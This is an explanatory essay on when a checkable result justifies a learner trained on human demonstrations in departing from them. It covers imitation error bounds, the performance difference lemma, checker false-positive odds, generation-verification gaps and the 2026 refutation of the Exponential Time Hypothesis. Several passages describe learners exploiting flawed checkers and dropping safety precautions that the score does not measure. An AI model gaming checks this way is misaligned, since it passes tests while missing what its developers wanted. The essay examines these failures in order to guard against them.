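# When a checkable result justifies a learner in departing from human demonstrations

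## Learning from human examples and learning from results

Imitation learning trains a computer program to do a task by having it copy people who already do it. Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers often use the two methods in that order. They first train a Go program, for example, or a language model that solves mathematics problems, to reproduce what people have done. The program then practices against a score that does not come from those people, such as the outcome of a game or the result of an automated proof check. During practice it may begin to do things those people would not have done. Some of these are discoveries, and others are mistakes that still score well, so anyone who relies on such a program has to decide when a good score justifies trusting it over the people it learned from.

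### Copying people

Both methods train a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Today the rule is usually a neural network. In chess, the situations are positions and the actions are legal moves. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the actions are the words or word fragments that could come next. The *learner* is the program being trained, and the *demonstrators* are the people whose recorded behavior it copies.

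Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, credits the founding example of imitation learning to Dean Pomerleau, who in the late 1980s drove a vehicle while a camera recorded coarse images of the road. He paired the images with steering angles and trained a small neural network to predict the angle from the image. Most imitation learning since then has also trained a model to predict the human's next action. In the simplest version, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024) set out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, training selects the policy that disagrees with the demonstrator on the fewest recorded steps. Language models have the same target but use a smoother penalty, which grows as the model gives less probability to the word a person wrote. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to define good performance. People can often show a robot how to grasp a cup when they would struggle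 to write a scoring rule for grasping.

A learner trained only to predict human demonstrations does best by copying them perfectly, mistakes included. If the demonstrators blunder in a certain position a third of the time, an ideal predictor gives the blunder a probability of one third. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue on these grounds that imitation can reproduce many human abilities competently but probably cannot go beyond them on many important topics. They imagine an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits. Copying that reasoning more accurately would not have corrected the explanation.

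A learner that only imitates can sometimes outperform the people it learned from. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, lists how this can happen as a common point of confusion. One explanation comes from *Transcendence* (2024), for which researchers trained chess models only on games by players up to a set rating (1000, 1300 or 1500). The models could play above that rating, but only at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable move nearly every time. This amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. If six players in ten find the right move and the other four make four different mistakes, the vote is right every time, though the average player is not. This depends on the errors being scattered, because if most of the demonstrators make the same mistake, the vote will select that mistake.

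Over a long task, copying more often lands below the teachers than above them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how far below. Let ε be the rate at which the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured on situations the demonstrator meets; let T be the number of steps, and J the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Then

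J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally explains why the loss can grow as T²ε rather than Tε. The learner can first depart from the demonstrator at any of T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, and if it doesn't recover, it can lose reward at every remaining step. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Tε is 0.1 steps and T²ε is 10 steps.

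This is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems reach it. Foster and colleagues later proved that the loss grows only in proportion to T when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses one policy throughout with the right penalty. When the demonstrator's choices vary at random, growth with the square of T is still unavoidable in general. For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error of simple policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

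In a racing video game that Bagnell describes, a learner that simply copied recorded human driving failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of data brought that rate close to zero. Letting the learner drive while the teacher supplied the right steering angle for the situations it got into cut failures nearly to zero with the same number of examples. But the corrections still train the learner to match the teacher, so they give it no reason to do better than the teacher.

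### Practicing against a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model on what worked rather than on what a person would do. There are many algorithms for this. In the simple one that Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use as an illustration in *Mind the Gap*, the model produces many answers to a question, a filter discards those that score below a threshold, and the model learns to imitate the rest.

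A gentler version multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The number β controls how far each update can move the policy. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.1, right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and β is 0.5. The probability of the right answer rises to about 0.45 after one update and about 0.86 after two.

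Human demonstrations affect that calculation only through the starting probabilities. An answer that people would almost never give gains probability at the same proportional rate as a conventional answer with the same score. A wrong answer with a high score also becomes more likely. An answer that starts at exactly zero probability stays there, which is one reason to copy people first. Imitation gives sensible attempts some probability, which practice can then increase.

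Developers often train a model on people's ratings of whether a proposed action seems good. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and they argue that it again limits the learner, which cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. They propose scoring an action by its consequences instead, which people can still do. For example, a guest can eat a cake and report that it was dry, whereas a rater who reads the recipe and guesses at the cake's quality is prejudging.

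### Checkers and their mistakes

A *checker* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a finished attempt. Many papers call it a verifier, and some use that word more broadly for anything that assigns a score.

Sudoku is a clear example of a task with a checkable result. The player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains the digits 1 to 9, without changing the digits already printed. Finding the solution may mean trying and abandoning many candidates. To check one, a program looks for missing or repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and compares the grid with the printed clues. The check doesn't require any information about who filled in the grid or how an experienced player would have solved it.

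The exact property a checker tests is its *specification*, and this can differ from what people wanted. If a Sudoku checker confirms only that each row, column and box adds up to 45, a grid with a five in every cell passes. If it tests every row, column and box correctly but ignores the printed clues, a learner can submit the same memorized grid for every puzzle. In both cases the program runs as written, and the fault is in the specification.

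A *false positive* is a wrong attempt that the checker accepts, like the grid of fives. A *false negative* is a right attempt that the checker rejects. For example, a misprinted puzzle might have two valid solutions. If the checker compares each attempt with the one solution in its answer file, it will reject the other.

In training, a false negative wastes a good example, while a false positive teaches a bad one. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which trained a scoring model to label demonstrations of uneven quality as good or bad, treated false positives as the greater risk for what the policy learns. The scoring model made more false positives on the least expert demonstrators, before further training corrected most of the errors. Checkers also vary widely in how often they err. A Sudoku checker with the right specification need never be wrong, whereas language models that judge other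 models' answers have high false positive rates, according to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025).

### Two things called the generation-verification gap

A Sudoku grid takes much longer to fill than to check. Here, *generation-verification gap* means the difference between the effort of finding a good answer and the effort of checking one. The blog essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* also uses Sudoku as an example and calls this difference "asymmetry of verification". Defined this way, the gap is a property of a task and the tools available for it, and people can widen it, for instance by preparing an answer key in advance.

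Much of the language-model literature instead uses the phrase for the difference between the answers a model can produce and the answers that it, or another judge, can identify as right. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, object that researchers speak of "the" gap across very different settings, and they distinguish at least three: recalling facts, solving problems whose answers a computation can check, and judging matters of taste. Papers also calculate the gap differently. Saad-Falcon and colleagues take the share of questions on which at least one of K sampled answers is right and subtract the share on which the selection method picks a right one. Song and colleagues measure how much filtering a model's answers by a verifier's scores improves its accuracy. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) makes a similar comparison between choosing from several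 answers and giving one.

The two gaps move in opposite directions as a model gets better at choosing among its answers. Suppose its first answer is right on 40 questions in 100, ten tries include a right answer on 90, and it chooses a right one on 70. The first gap, between 90 and 70, is 20 points, and the second, between 70 and 40, is 30. If the model improves until it chooses a right answer on 85, the first gap shrinks to 5 and the second grows to 45. A claim that a method "shrinks the gap" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which gap.

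A model can have a gap in this second sense even when it cannot produce any correct answers. In an experiment from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), researchers trained a small language model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. The model accurately distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones but could not generate a single correct route.

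That kind of recognition is useful, but it is a poor substitute for an outside check. Davidson and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but accepted both the old and the new one when asked to confirm a proposed cure. Song and colleagues found that the gain from having a model filter its own answers fell to zero within a few rounds, and that many small models gained nothing. A model's judgment comes largely from the same human text as its answers, so its approval adds little evidence that is independent of the demonstrators.

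### Why a departure needs a license

A *departure* is an action or answer that the learner chooses and the demonstrators would have been unlikely to choose. A *license* is evidence, independent of the demonstrators' judgment, strong enough to justify a departure. The point of practice is to improve on the demonstrators, so requiring a license may seem odd.

The simplest reason to stay close to the demonstrations is that the demonstrators are usually right. Developers choose people who can do the task, and there are far more ways to do most tasks badly than well, so an unusual action picked without further evidence is probably a mistake. It also tends to lead to unfamiliar situations. The compounding errors above begin with unintended departures, as when one odd turn of the wheel puts the car near the edge of the road, where there are few recordings to learn from.

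*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) reports similar evidence from a laboratory experiment with people. Participants repeatedly saw accumulating raw data and one another's opinions. They copied each other, and the copying improved their performance, although an ideal reasoner in that setting would not have copied. The researchers add that the result would be very poor if everyone ignored the data and copied everyone else. These findings support starting with deference and letting evidence overrule it, though people in a laboratory are only a rough guide to machines in training.

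The other reason is that demonstrators' habits can include precautions that the score doesn't measure. An electrician who has switched off a circuit may still test the wire before touching it. If the score records only whether the lamp works and how long the job took, practice against that score will tend to remove the test because it only adds time. The accident it guards against is so rare that thousands of scored attempts might not include one. Recordings of the electrician's work include the test, though they don't explain its purpose.

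Nobody can say in general how much safety knowledge habits like this contain, because the people who have that knowledge have not written it down. Bagnell describes a milder form of the problem, in which a human operator's choices in guiding a walking robot over rough ground are hard to express as rules, and teachers often cannot state what they are trying to minimize. A learner can pick up some of this knowledge by copying them. If it then departs from their example because of a score, it keeps only what the score measures and any habits that its practice happens to leave unchanged.

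For the same reason, whether a learner can surpass its teachers is a separate question from whether it is justified in acting against them. The first can be answered by counting results over many attempts. The chess models that outplayed their demonstrators did so by pooling human choices, with no checker in their training. If such a model disagrees with a strong player about a move, its preference still summarizes human choices, and its better average performance is only indirect evidence about that position.

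A checkable result can also justify a learner in rejecting the judgment of a much stronger player. Suppose a beginner fills in a Sudoku grid, and an expert glances at it and says that the seven in the corner cannot be right. If the grid passes a check against all the rules and the printed clues, the beginner was justified in keeping the seven.

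## When a departure from the demonstrator is justified

Checking a finished Sudoku grid settles a dispute about one answer. In longer tasks, a learner makes many choices before it reaches a checkable result, and a bad choice late in the task can lead to a bad result despite a good departure early on. Judging each departure therefore requires knowing how much it contributed to the result.

### What each departure contributes

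Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for this, which researchers now call the performance difference lemma. It compares two policies. Here the old policy copies the demonstrators and the new one sometimes departs from them:

J(new) − J(old) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[A_old(s, a)]

J is the expected total reward of a run, so higher is better (in the bound on copying errors above, J stood for cost). A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A situation, usually called a state, is written s, and an action is written a.

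A_old(s, a) is the *advantage* of action a in state s. It is the reward expected from s onward if a is taken once and the old policy chooses every later action, minus the reward expected if the old policy chooses every action. E is an average over the states and actions that occur under the *new* policy. It gives later steps less weight, as J does. The factor 1/(1−γ) turns this average into a total. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 100, as if the run had about 100 steps that mattered.

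*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives a simpler form of the lemma for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. In this form, the difference in performance between the policies is the sum of the average advantage at each step.

Suppose a delivery program has learned a two-step task from drivers who always use the motorway and arrive on time 60% of the time. The new policy instead takes a back road and goes right at a fork, which gets the parcel there on time 90% of the time. The policy copied from the drivers, who never reach this fork, would go left because that leads back to the motorway, and would then be on time only 20% of the time. An on-time delivery earns a reward of 1.

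- Turning onto the back road has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, because the calculation lets the old policy take over at the fork and go left.
- Going right at the fork has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.2 = +0.7.

The sum is +0.3, the difference between 90% and 60%. The example also shows why the lemma holds. If the new policy drives for zero, one or two steps before the old one takes over, the parcel arrives on time 60%, 20% or 90% of the time, respectively. Each change in this percentage is the advantage of one action, so the advantages add up to the whole difference.

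Someone who studied only the drivers' own route would have rejected the turn-off, since it looks 40 points worse. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose the copied policy would handle the fork well and be on time 80% of the time, while the new policy goes the wrong way there and is on time only 10% of the time. The turn-off now has an advantage of +0.2 and the choice at the fork −0.7, so a departure that looked promising lowers the on-time rate by 50 points overall. In both versions the decisive evidence is about the fork, which the drivers' recordings don't cover. Evidence for a departure has to come from the states that the learner will visit, including those its demonstrators never saw.

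Kakade and Langford point out that small changes to a policy improve it in proportion to the average advantage in the states it already visits, but its distance from the best policy depends on advantages in the states the best policy visits. A policy can therefore seem impossible to improve even when large gains exist in states it rarely reaches. They describe a row of 50 states with the goal at the far end, where two of the three available actions lead away from the goal. A policy that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then it gets no information about which actions are good. They recommend starting practice runs from a wide range of states, and suggest using prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go. Recordings of competent people are one source of such knowledge.

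*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that moving a language model's choice of next word slightly toward a teacher model's choice can lower the expected score when the teacher favors words from which the learner tends to finish badly. A novice who copies a racing driver's speed into a corner has a similar problem, because that speed is right only for someone who can steer through the rest of it.

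### Learning to beat a flawed teacher

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) gave an early guarantee for a learner whose teacher may be poor. Earlier methods of the same kind guaranteed only that the learner would do almost as well as the teacher, which is of little use if the teacher is the system one wants to replace. The paper covers tasks that build an output piece by piece, such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence word by word.

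Their algorithm is called LOLS, for Locally Optimal Learning to Search. The learner works through the task on its own up to some step and there tries every available action. After each action the program completes the task, with the teacher in control with probability β and the learner in control otherwise. It compares the final results, which it scores by a *loss* that counts mistakes, and trains the learner to prefer the actions that led to low losses. The guarantee has this form:

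β · (learner's loss − teacher's loss) + (1 − β) · (what the learner could still gain from one-step changes) ≤ T · δ

T is the number of steps. The gain from one-step changes is the improvement available from changing a single decision, added up over all the steps, and it can't be negative. The term δ measures how far the learner's choices during training fell short of the best ones available. If the right-hand side is small, either the learner does about as well as the teacher and changing any one of its decisions would help little, or the teacher's term is well below zero, which means the learner is already much better than the teacher.

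This is weaker than a guarantee that the learner will outperform the teacher. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement* that LOLS need not outperform a flawed expert on average, and that δ does not always shrink to zero with more data. Chang and colleagues also show that when a policy is improved one decision at a time, the number of updates needed can double with each extra step in the task.

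The LOLS experiments used programs of controlled quality as teachers. The score was the percentage of words in *Wall Street Journal* sentences that the learner attached to the right word in the grammatical tree. LOLS scored 90.5% with an optimal teacher and 89.4% with a bad one that chose arbitrary legal actions. A learner that practiced only in states the bad teacher had reached, and let that teacher complete every attempt, scored 68.7%. When the learner practiced in states it had reached itself but the bad teacher still completed every attempt, the score rose only to 75.8%. LOLS could overrule the bad teacher because its loss came from a set of correctly labeled sentences.

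Cheng and colleagues trained several learners on simulated robots with the help of a mediocre expert. Two of the methods estimated how well the expert would do from any given state, using only data from the expert's own runs. These methods beat the expert on simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, but on walking robots they did worse than reinforcement learning with no expert. The researchers attributed this mainly to the estimates failing in states the expert had not visited. Their own method, which imitates the expert for a short, randomly chosen period and then switches to reinforcement learning, outperformed the expert. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) applied a variant of LOLS to language models and likewise replaced the mixing of teacher and learner with a switch partway through training.

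### How strong a check has to be

The guarantees above assume that the learner sees its true result, but real checkers make mistakes. A checker's acceptance is evidence that an attempt is right only if the checker accepts right attempts more often than wrong ones. How likely an accepted departure is to be right depends on how often the learner's departures are right to begin with, the checker's *false-negative rate* (the share of right attempts it rejects), and its *false-positive rate* (the share of wrong attempts it accepts).

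Suppose 1 departure in 100 is right, which is plausible when the demonstrators are good and the learner is trying things more or less blindly. Suppose the checker also rejects 10% of right departures. Out of 10,000 departures, 100 are right, and the checker accepts 90 of them. The other 9,900 are wrong, and the table shows how many of those the checker accepts at different false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Right departures accepted | Wrong departures accepted | Chance that an accepted departure is right |
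|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | about 8% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | about 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 9.9 | about 90% |
| One in a million | 90 | 0.0099 | about 99.99% |

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after acceptance = prior odds × (1 − false-negative rate) / false-positive rate

In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 99. If the checker has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its acceptance multiplies them by 0.9/0.001 = 900, which gives odds of about 9 to 1. Aksu (2026) derives this rule from Bayes' theorem in *Odds Law* and notes that one acceptance cannot multiply the odds by more than this ratio, no matter how the learner found its answer.

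False positives matter far more than false negatives here. If the checker in the third row rejected half of all correct attempts instead of a tenth, an accepted departure would still be correct about 83% of the time, but the learner would miss more discoveries. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) sets a proof-judging system the goal of rejecting as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping the share of correct proofs it rejects under a small limit, because a system that builds on its own results will otherwise accumulate false lemmas, each of which can support more false ones.

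A stronger demonstrator calls for a stricter check, because it leaves less room for improvement and a smaller share of departures will be right. If that share falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, confidence in a departure accepted by the checker with a 0.1% false-positive rate falls from 90% to about 8%. Being 99% sure of an accepted departure requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 11,000 in the first case and 1 in 1.1 million in the second. A skilled learner makes this easier because it proposes fewer bad departures, which raises the prior odds.

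The rule also shows why a checker with high measured precision can be unreliable on a learner's departures: precision depends on what share of the checked answers are right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which gathers results on checkers used in training, reports that rule-based checkers of mathematics answers reach a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. They accept 86% to 93% of right answers on average. Suppose a checker's precision was measured at 99% on a collection in which half the answers were right. Its acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 99. If only 1 in 100 departures is right, an accepted departure is as likely to be wrong as right.

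Testing alone can't establish the extremely low rates in the bottom row. If a checker rejected all 500 wrong answers in a test, that would show only that its false acceptance rate is probably below about 0.6%. Anyone who relies on a rate of one in a million needs a reason to believe it based on how the checker works.

Running several checks can strengthen a weak checker. If their errors are independent, their ratios multiply, so three checks that each have error rates of 10% in both directions multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Language models that judge answers are often far from independent. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a panel of judgments by language models accepted 25 olympiad proofs, and an independent jury gave 23 of them full marks. The other two had passed all 24 judgments, eight from each of three versions of the model. If every judgment had been an independent coin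 toss, a wrong proof would have passed all 24 about once in 17 million attempts. Some wrong proofs evidently get past the same kind of judge every time. Accepting proofs that passed 14 of 16 judgments, instead of all 16, raised the false-positive rate from about 1% to 17%.

The checker's errors must also be independent of how the learner reached its answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 language models as both solvers and judges on nine sets of tasks. The better a model was at solving the tasks, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers that it or closely related models had produced. Better solvers were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the learner is least reliable on the departures that the learner finds convincing.

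Generating more answers doesn't make up for a weak checker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes a system that generates many answers and submits one at random from those the checker accepts. Its chance of success is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. More attempts bring the chance of an acceptance close to one but don't change the share that are correct. Training can lower that share, because it reinforces any answer the checker accepts, including wrong ones.

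### One checked answer, or a policy trained on checks

The odds rule applies to an answer that a checker has examined. With a strong enough checker, the learner's track record hardly matters. If only 1 in 1,000 of the learner's departures are right and the checker accepts one in a million wrong answers, a departure it accepts is still about 99.9% likely to be right.

Developers usually want training to produce a policy that they can use where there is no checker. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* separates two situations. In one, the problem comes with a check, such as a coding task with its own tests, and a program can search for a solution that passes. In the other, developers train a policy on a collection of related problems with an answer key, hoping that it will do well on new problems. Mathematics competitions are an example of the second. Checking a numerical answer against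 the key takes a moment, but confirming it without the key may be nearly as hard as solving the problem.

When such a policy departs from what people would have said on a new problem, no check has accepted its answer, so that evidence isn't available to raise the odds that it is right. Whether to trust the departure depends on how often the policy's past departures were right and on whether the new problem resembles the old ones. Suppose a policy is right on 95 of 100 test problems. It gives the usual human answer on 90 of them and is right every time, but it departs on the other ten and is right on five. The relevant record for a new departure is five out of ten, not the overall 95 out of 100.

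Evidence is mixed on how far the training carries over to other tasks. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when an automatic checker accepts its answer. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training problems contained almost no programming. Its score on a set of very hard science questions stayed at 43.4%. In open-ended conversation, where another language model compared its replies with those of an older model, its win rate rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. The same model reached 79.4% when trained on conversations instead, with rewards from a model of human preferences. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 65.0%.

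Passing checks in mathematics was therefore good evidence of improvement in programming, weaker evidence of improvement in conversation, and no evidence of improvement on the science questions. The checks alone could not show this, so the researchers had to measure each area separately, and for conversation they had to rely on a judge that can be wrong. Even on a test of competition mathematics, the trained model answered only 79.8% of the problems correctly. Its training is a reason to expect better answers on average, but a user who needs to know whether a particular answer is correct still has to check it.

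A policy can also create its own checks as it works. *Rethinking Verifiability* gives the example of a program that receives only a written description of a coding task, writes tests from it, and then searches for code that passes them. The post notes that passing these tests is a means to producing code that would pass the real check. If the program misinterprets the description, its tests may contain the same error.

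### The same goal by another method

One could object that departing from the demonstrations doesn't overrule anyone, because people chose the checker. A Go program that plays a move no professional would play still plays to win, as the professionals did. On this view, the learner keeps its teachers' goal and departs only from their method, and the teachers would agree once they saw the result.

Part of this is right. The Sudoku expert who doubted the seven in the corner accepts the rules of Sudoku, so the finished grid gives the expert a reason to change that judgment without any appeal to a higher authority. Inverse reinforcement learning also treats people's behavior as evidence of their goals. As *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes it, a program looks for a scoring rule under which an expert's observed behavior is close to the best possible. A learner that had found the right rule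 could pursue the goal better than the expert did.

But goals are hard to separate from methods by observing behavior. A scoring rule that gives every action the same score makes any behavior optimal, so a program cannot identify a single goal from recordings alone. If the program assumes that experts act almost optimally, it will also tend to interpret a common mistake as something they wanted. It can make the opposite error too. In recordings, the electrician's habit of testing the wire looks like part of a slow method, but it serves a separate goal, staying alive.

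The people who choose the checker are often not the demonstrators. For example, a developer may write a test for a program that learned from thousands of strangers' code. The developer's approval of the test is weak evidence of what those strangers were trying to achieve or what dangers their habits guarded against.

The objection fails outright when a result can pass the check and still miss the goal. *Checking the Checkers* describes an answer checker that accepts results that are off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or more. A model that departs from its teachers' method and answers 12,346 when the right answer is 12,345 passes this check but misses the teachers' goal. The developers did not want that answer, even though they installed the checker. The false-positive rate for this kind of error is 100%, however low the average over all wrong answers.

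*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains a program to operate ordinary computer software, requires the automatic check for each task to reject the computer's starting state and accept an example of the finished state. A check can meet both conditions and still accept a wrong result. For example, if the instruction is to rename a file and keep a backup, a check that looks only for the new name meets both conditions but also accepts a computer on which the backup is missing. The developers therefore run a second stage, which examines whether the check matches the instruction or only the example.

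The false-positive rate in the odds rule should be the share of attempts failing the *goal* that still pass the check. In the worked example, suppose that 1% of the departures that fail the goal happen to satisfy the specification. A program that applies the specification without error then accepts 99 wrong departures for every 90 right ones, and confidence is back at 48%. To raise that figure, the developers would have to change what the program tests, because making it more reliable would not help.

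## Why checking has to be cheaper than finding

Even a checker that tests the right property and never makes a mistake is useful only if it can be run often enough. When the demonstrators are good, most departures are wrong, so a learner needs many checks to find the rare right ones. Sudoku suits this kind of search because checking a grid takes far less work than filling one in. Theoretical computer scientists have studied this difference between checking and finding since the 1970s.

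### Puzzles that are quick to check

A standard example is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Suppose a host must decide which of 50 people to invite, subject to a list of conditions. Each condition offers three options, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Carla", and the guest list must satisfy at least one. The question is whether any guest list satisfies every condition.

If there are 200 conditions, the host can check a proposed list by looking at no more than 600 options. Finding a list that works is harder, because there are 2⁵⁰ possible lists, about 10¹⁵, and a computer testing a million per second would need about 36 years to try them all. Each extra person doubles that time. Better methods rule out many lists at once, but nobody has found one that is fast on every such puzzle.

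A guest list that works is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a program quickly confirm a "yes" answer. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate. "Quickly" means in *polynomial time*, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. *P* is the class of such questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a program that can quickly find the answer can ignore the certificate.

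The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. Scott Aaronson puts it informally in *P vs. NP for Dummies* as whether trying exponentially many possibilities one by one is ever essentially the best method. Most theorists believe that P and NP differ, and Bill Gasarch gives two reasons in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The first is that many people have looked for a fast method for 3-SAT and failed. The second, which he finds more convincing, is that 3-SAT is *NP-complete*. This means that a program can quickly translate any question in NP into a 3-SAT puzzle, so a fast method for 3-SAT would be a fast method for everything in NP.

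Neither reason is a proof, and the problem remains open. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about formulas built from additions and multiplications. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), theorists have regarded this statement as a warmup for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

### The hypothesis that fell in October 2026

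If P and NP differ, the next question is by how much. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced a widely believed answer in 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n variables. In the example, the variables are the people the host might invite.

AI models at two companies refuted it. OpenAI announced its result on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes

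2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O allows for a constant multiplier. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so however small c is, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with its own algorithm. An internal model found the core of it on October 16 with no human input, in 14 million tokens (words or word fragments) of output. Both companies also produced versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

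The refutation is itself a strongly justified departure from expert judgment. Gasarch's post reproduces a note he wrote two years earlier, which defended the hypothesis because many people had worked on 3-SAT without refuting it and because he thought it was true. The note made the same case for two other hypotheses, about adding numbers and finding shortest paths, which were also refuted in October. Experts had failed for decades to find a faster method, which showed that one was hard for people to find but was weak evidence that none exists. Fortnow reports that Impagliazzo and Paturi will help verify and study the proof that refutes their own hypothesis.

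In theory, the gap between finding and checking is smaller for 3-SAT than most experts thought. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support, although Fortnow points out that they could still be true. The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result doesn't settle P versus NP.

It also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. The best algorithms for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for a short route through n cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. If a translation turned 100 cities into 10,000 variables, a method far faster than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps could still be far slower than 2¹⁰⁰. Gasarch suggests replacing the old hypothesis with a weaker one, that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(n^c) steps.

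The algorithm saves no work for the host with 50 possible guests. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's paper, that the version with the running time above does an exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

This kind of theory describes the hardest puzzles as they grow without limit. Someone training a learner faces specific problems of a limited size, which may be easier. For example, existing programs quickly solve many large 3-SAT puzzles that arise in engineering. To decide whether a search is worthwhile, the trainer needs to know how much computation the attempts and checks will take.

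### What a search costs

Suppose that each attempt costs g to generate and v to check, that attempts are independent, that each is right with probability p, and that the checker makes no mistakes. A search then needs 1/p attempts on average to find one right answer, so

expected cost per right answer = (g + v) / p

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each costs one cent to generate. If an automatic check also costs one cent, a right answer costs $0.02 × 10,000 = $200 on average. If a person has to review every attempt at $50 each, a right answer costs $50.01 × 10,000, or about $500,000, and making the attempts free would save only $100.

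Raising the success rate saves much more. At one success in 100, the search with human review costs about $5,000. Learning from people first helps raise the rate, but departures that improve on good demonstrators remain rare, so the price of a check limits how far a learner can depart from its teachers.

The formula also shows how cheap the check has to be. If a specialist could solve the problem directly for a price S, the search is cheaper only when

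g + v < p × S

If a specialist charges $2,000 and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the search pays only if an attempt and its check together cost less than 20 cents. With the $50 review, it pays only if more than about one attempt in 40 is right. If checking an answer costs as much as solving the problem (v = S), the search cannot pay at any success rate. If no specialist can solve the problem, the search pays only if its expected cost is less than the answer is worth.

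A cheap but unreliable check can reduce the number of expensive ones. Suppose the one-cent check accepts every right attempt but also one wrong attempt in 100, and a person reviews only what it accepts. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 101 reach the reviewer. The search costs $200 for the attempts and automatic checks plus about $5,050 for the reviews, which is about 1% of the cost of reviewing every attempt. The automatic check alone could not justify a departure here, because about 100 of the 101 attempts it accepts are wrong.

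### Verifier's law and work done in advance

Training needs far more checks than a single search, because a model improves gradually over many scored attempts. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule about this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). According to *verifier's law*, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that help:

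- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

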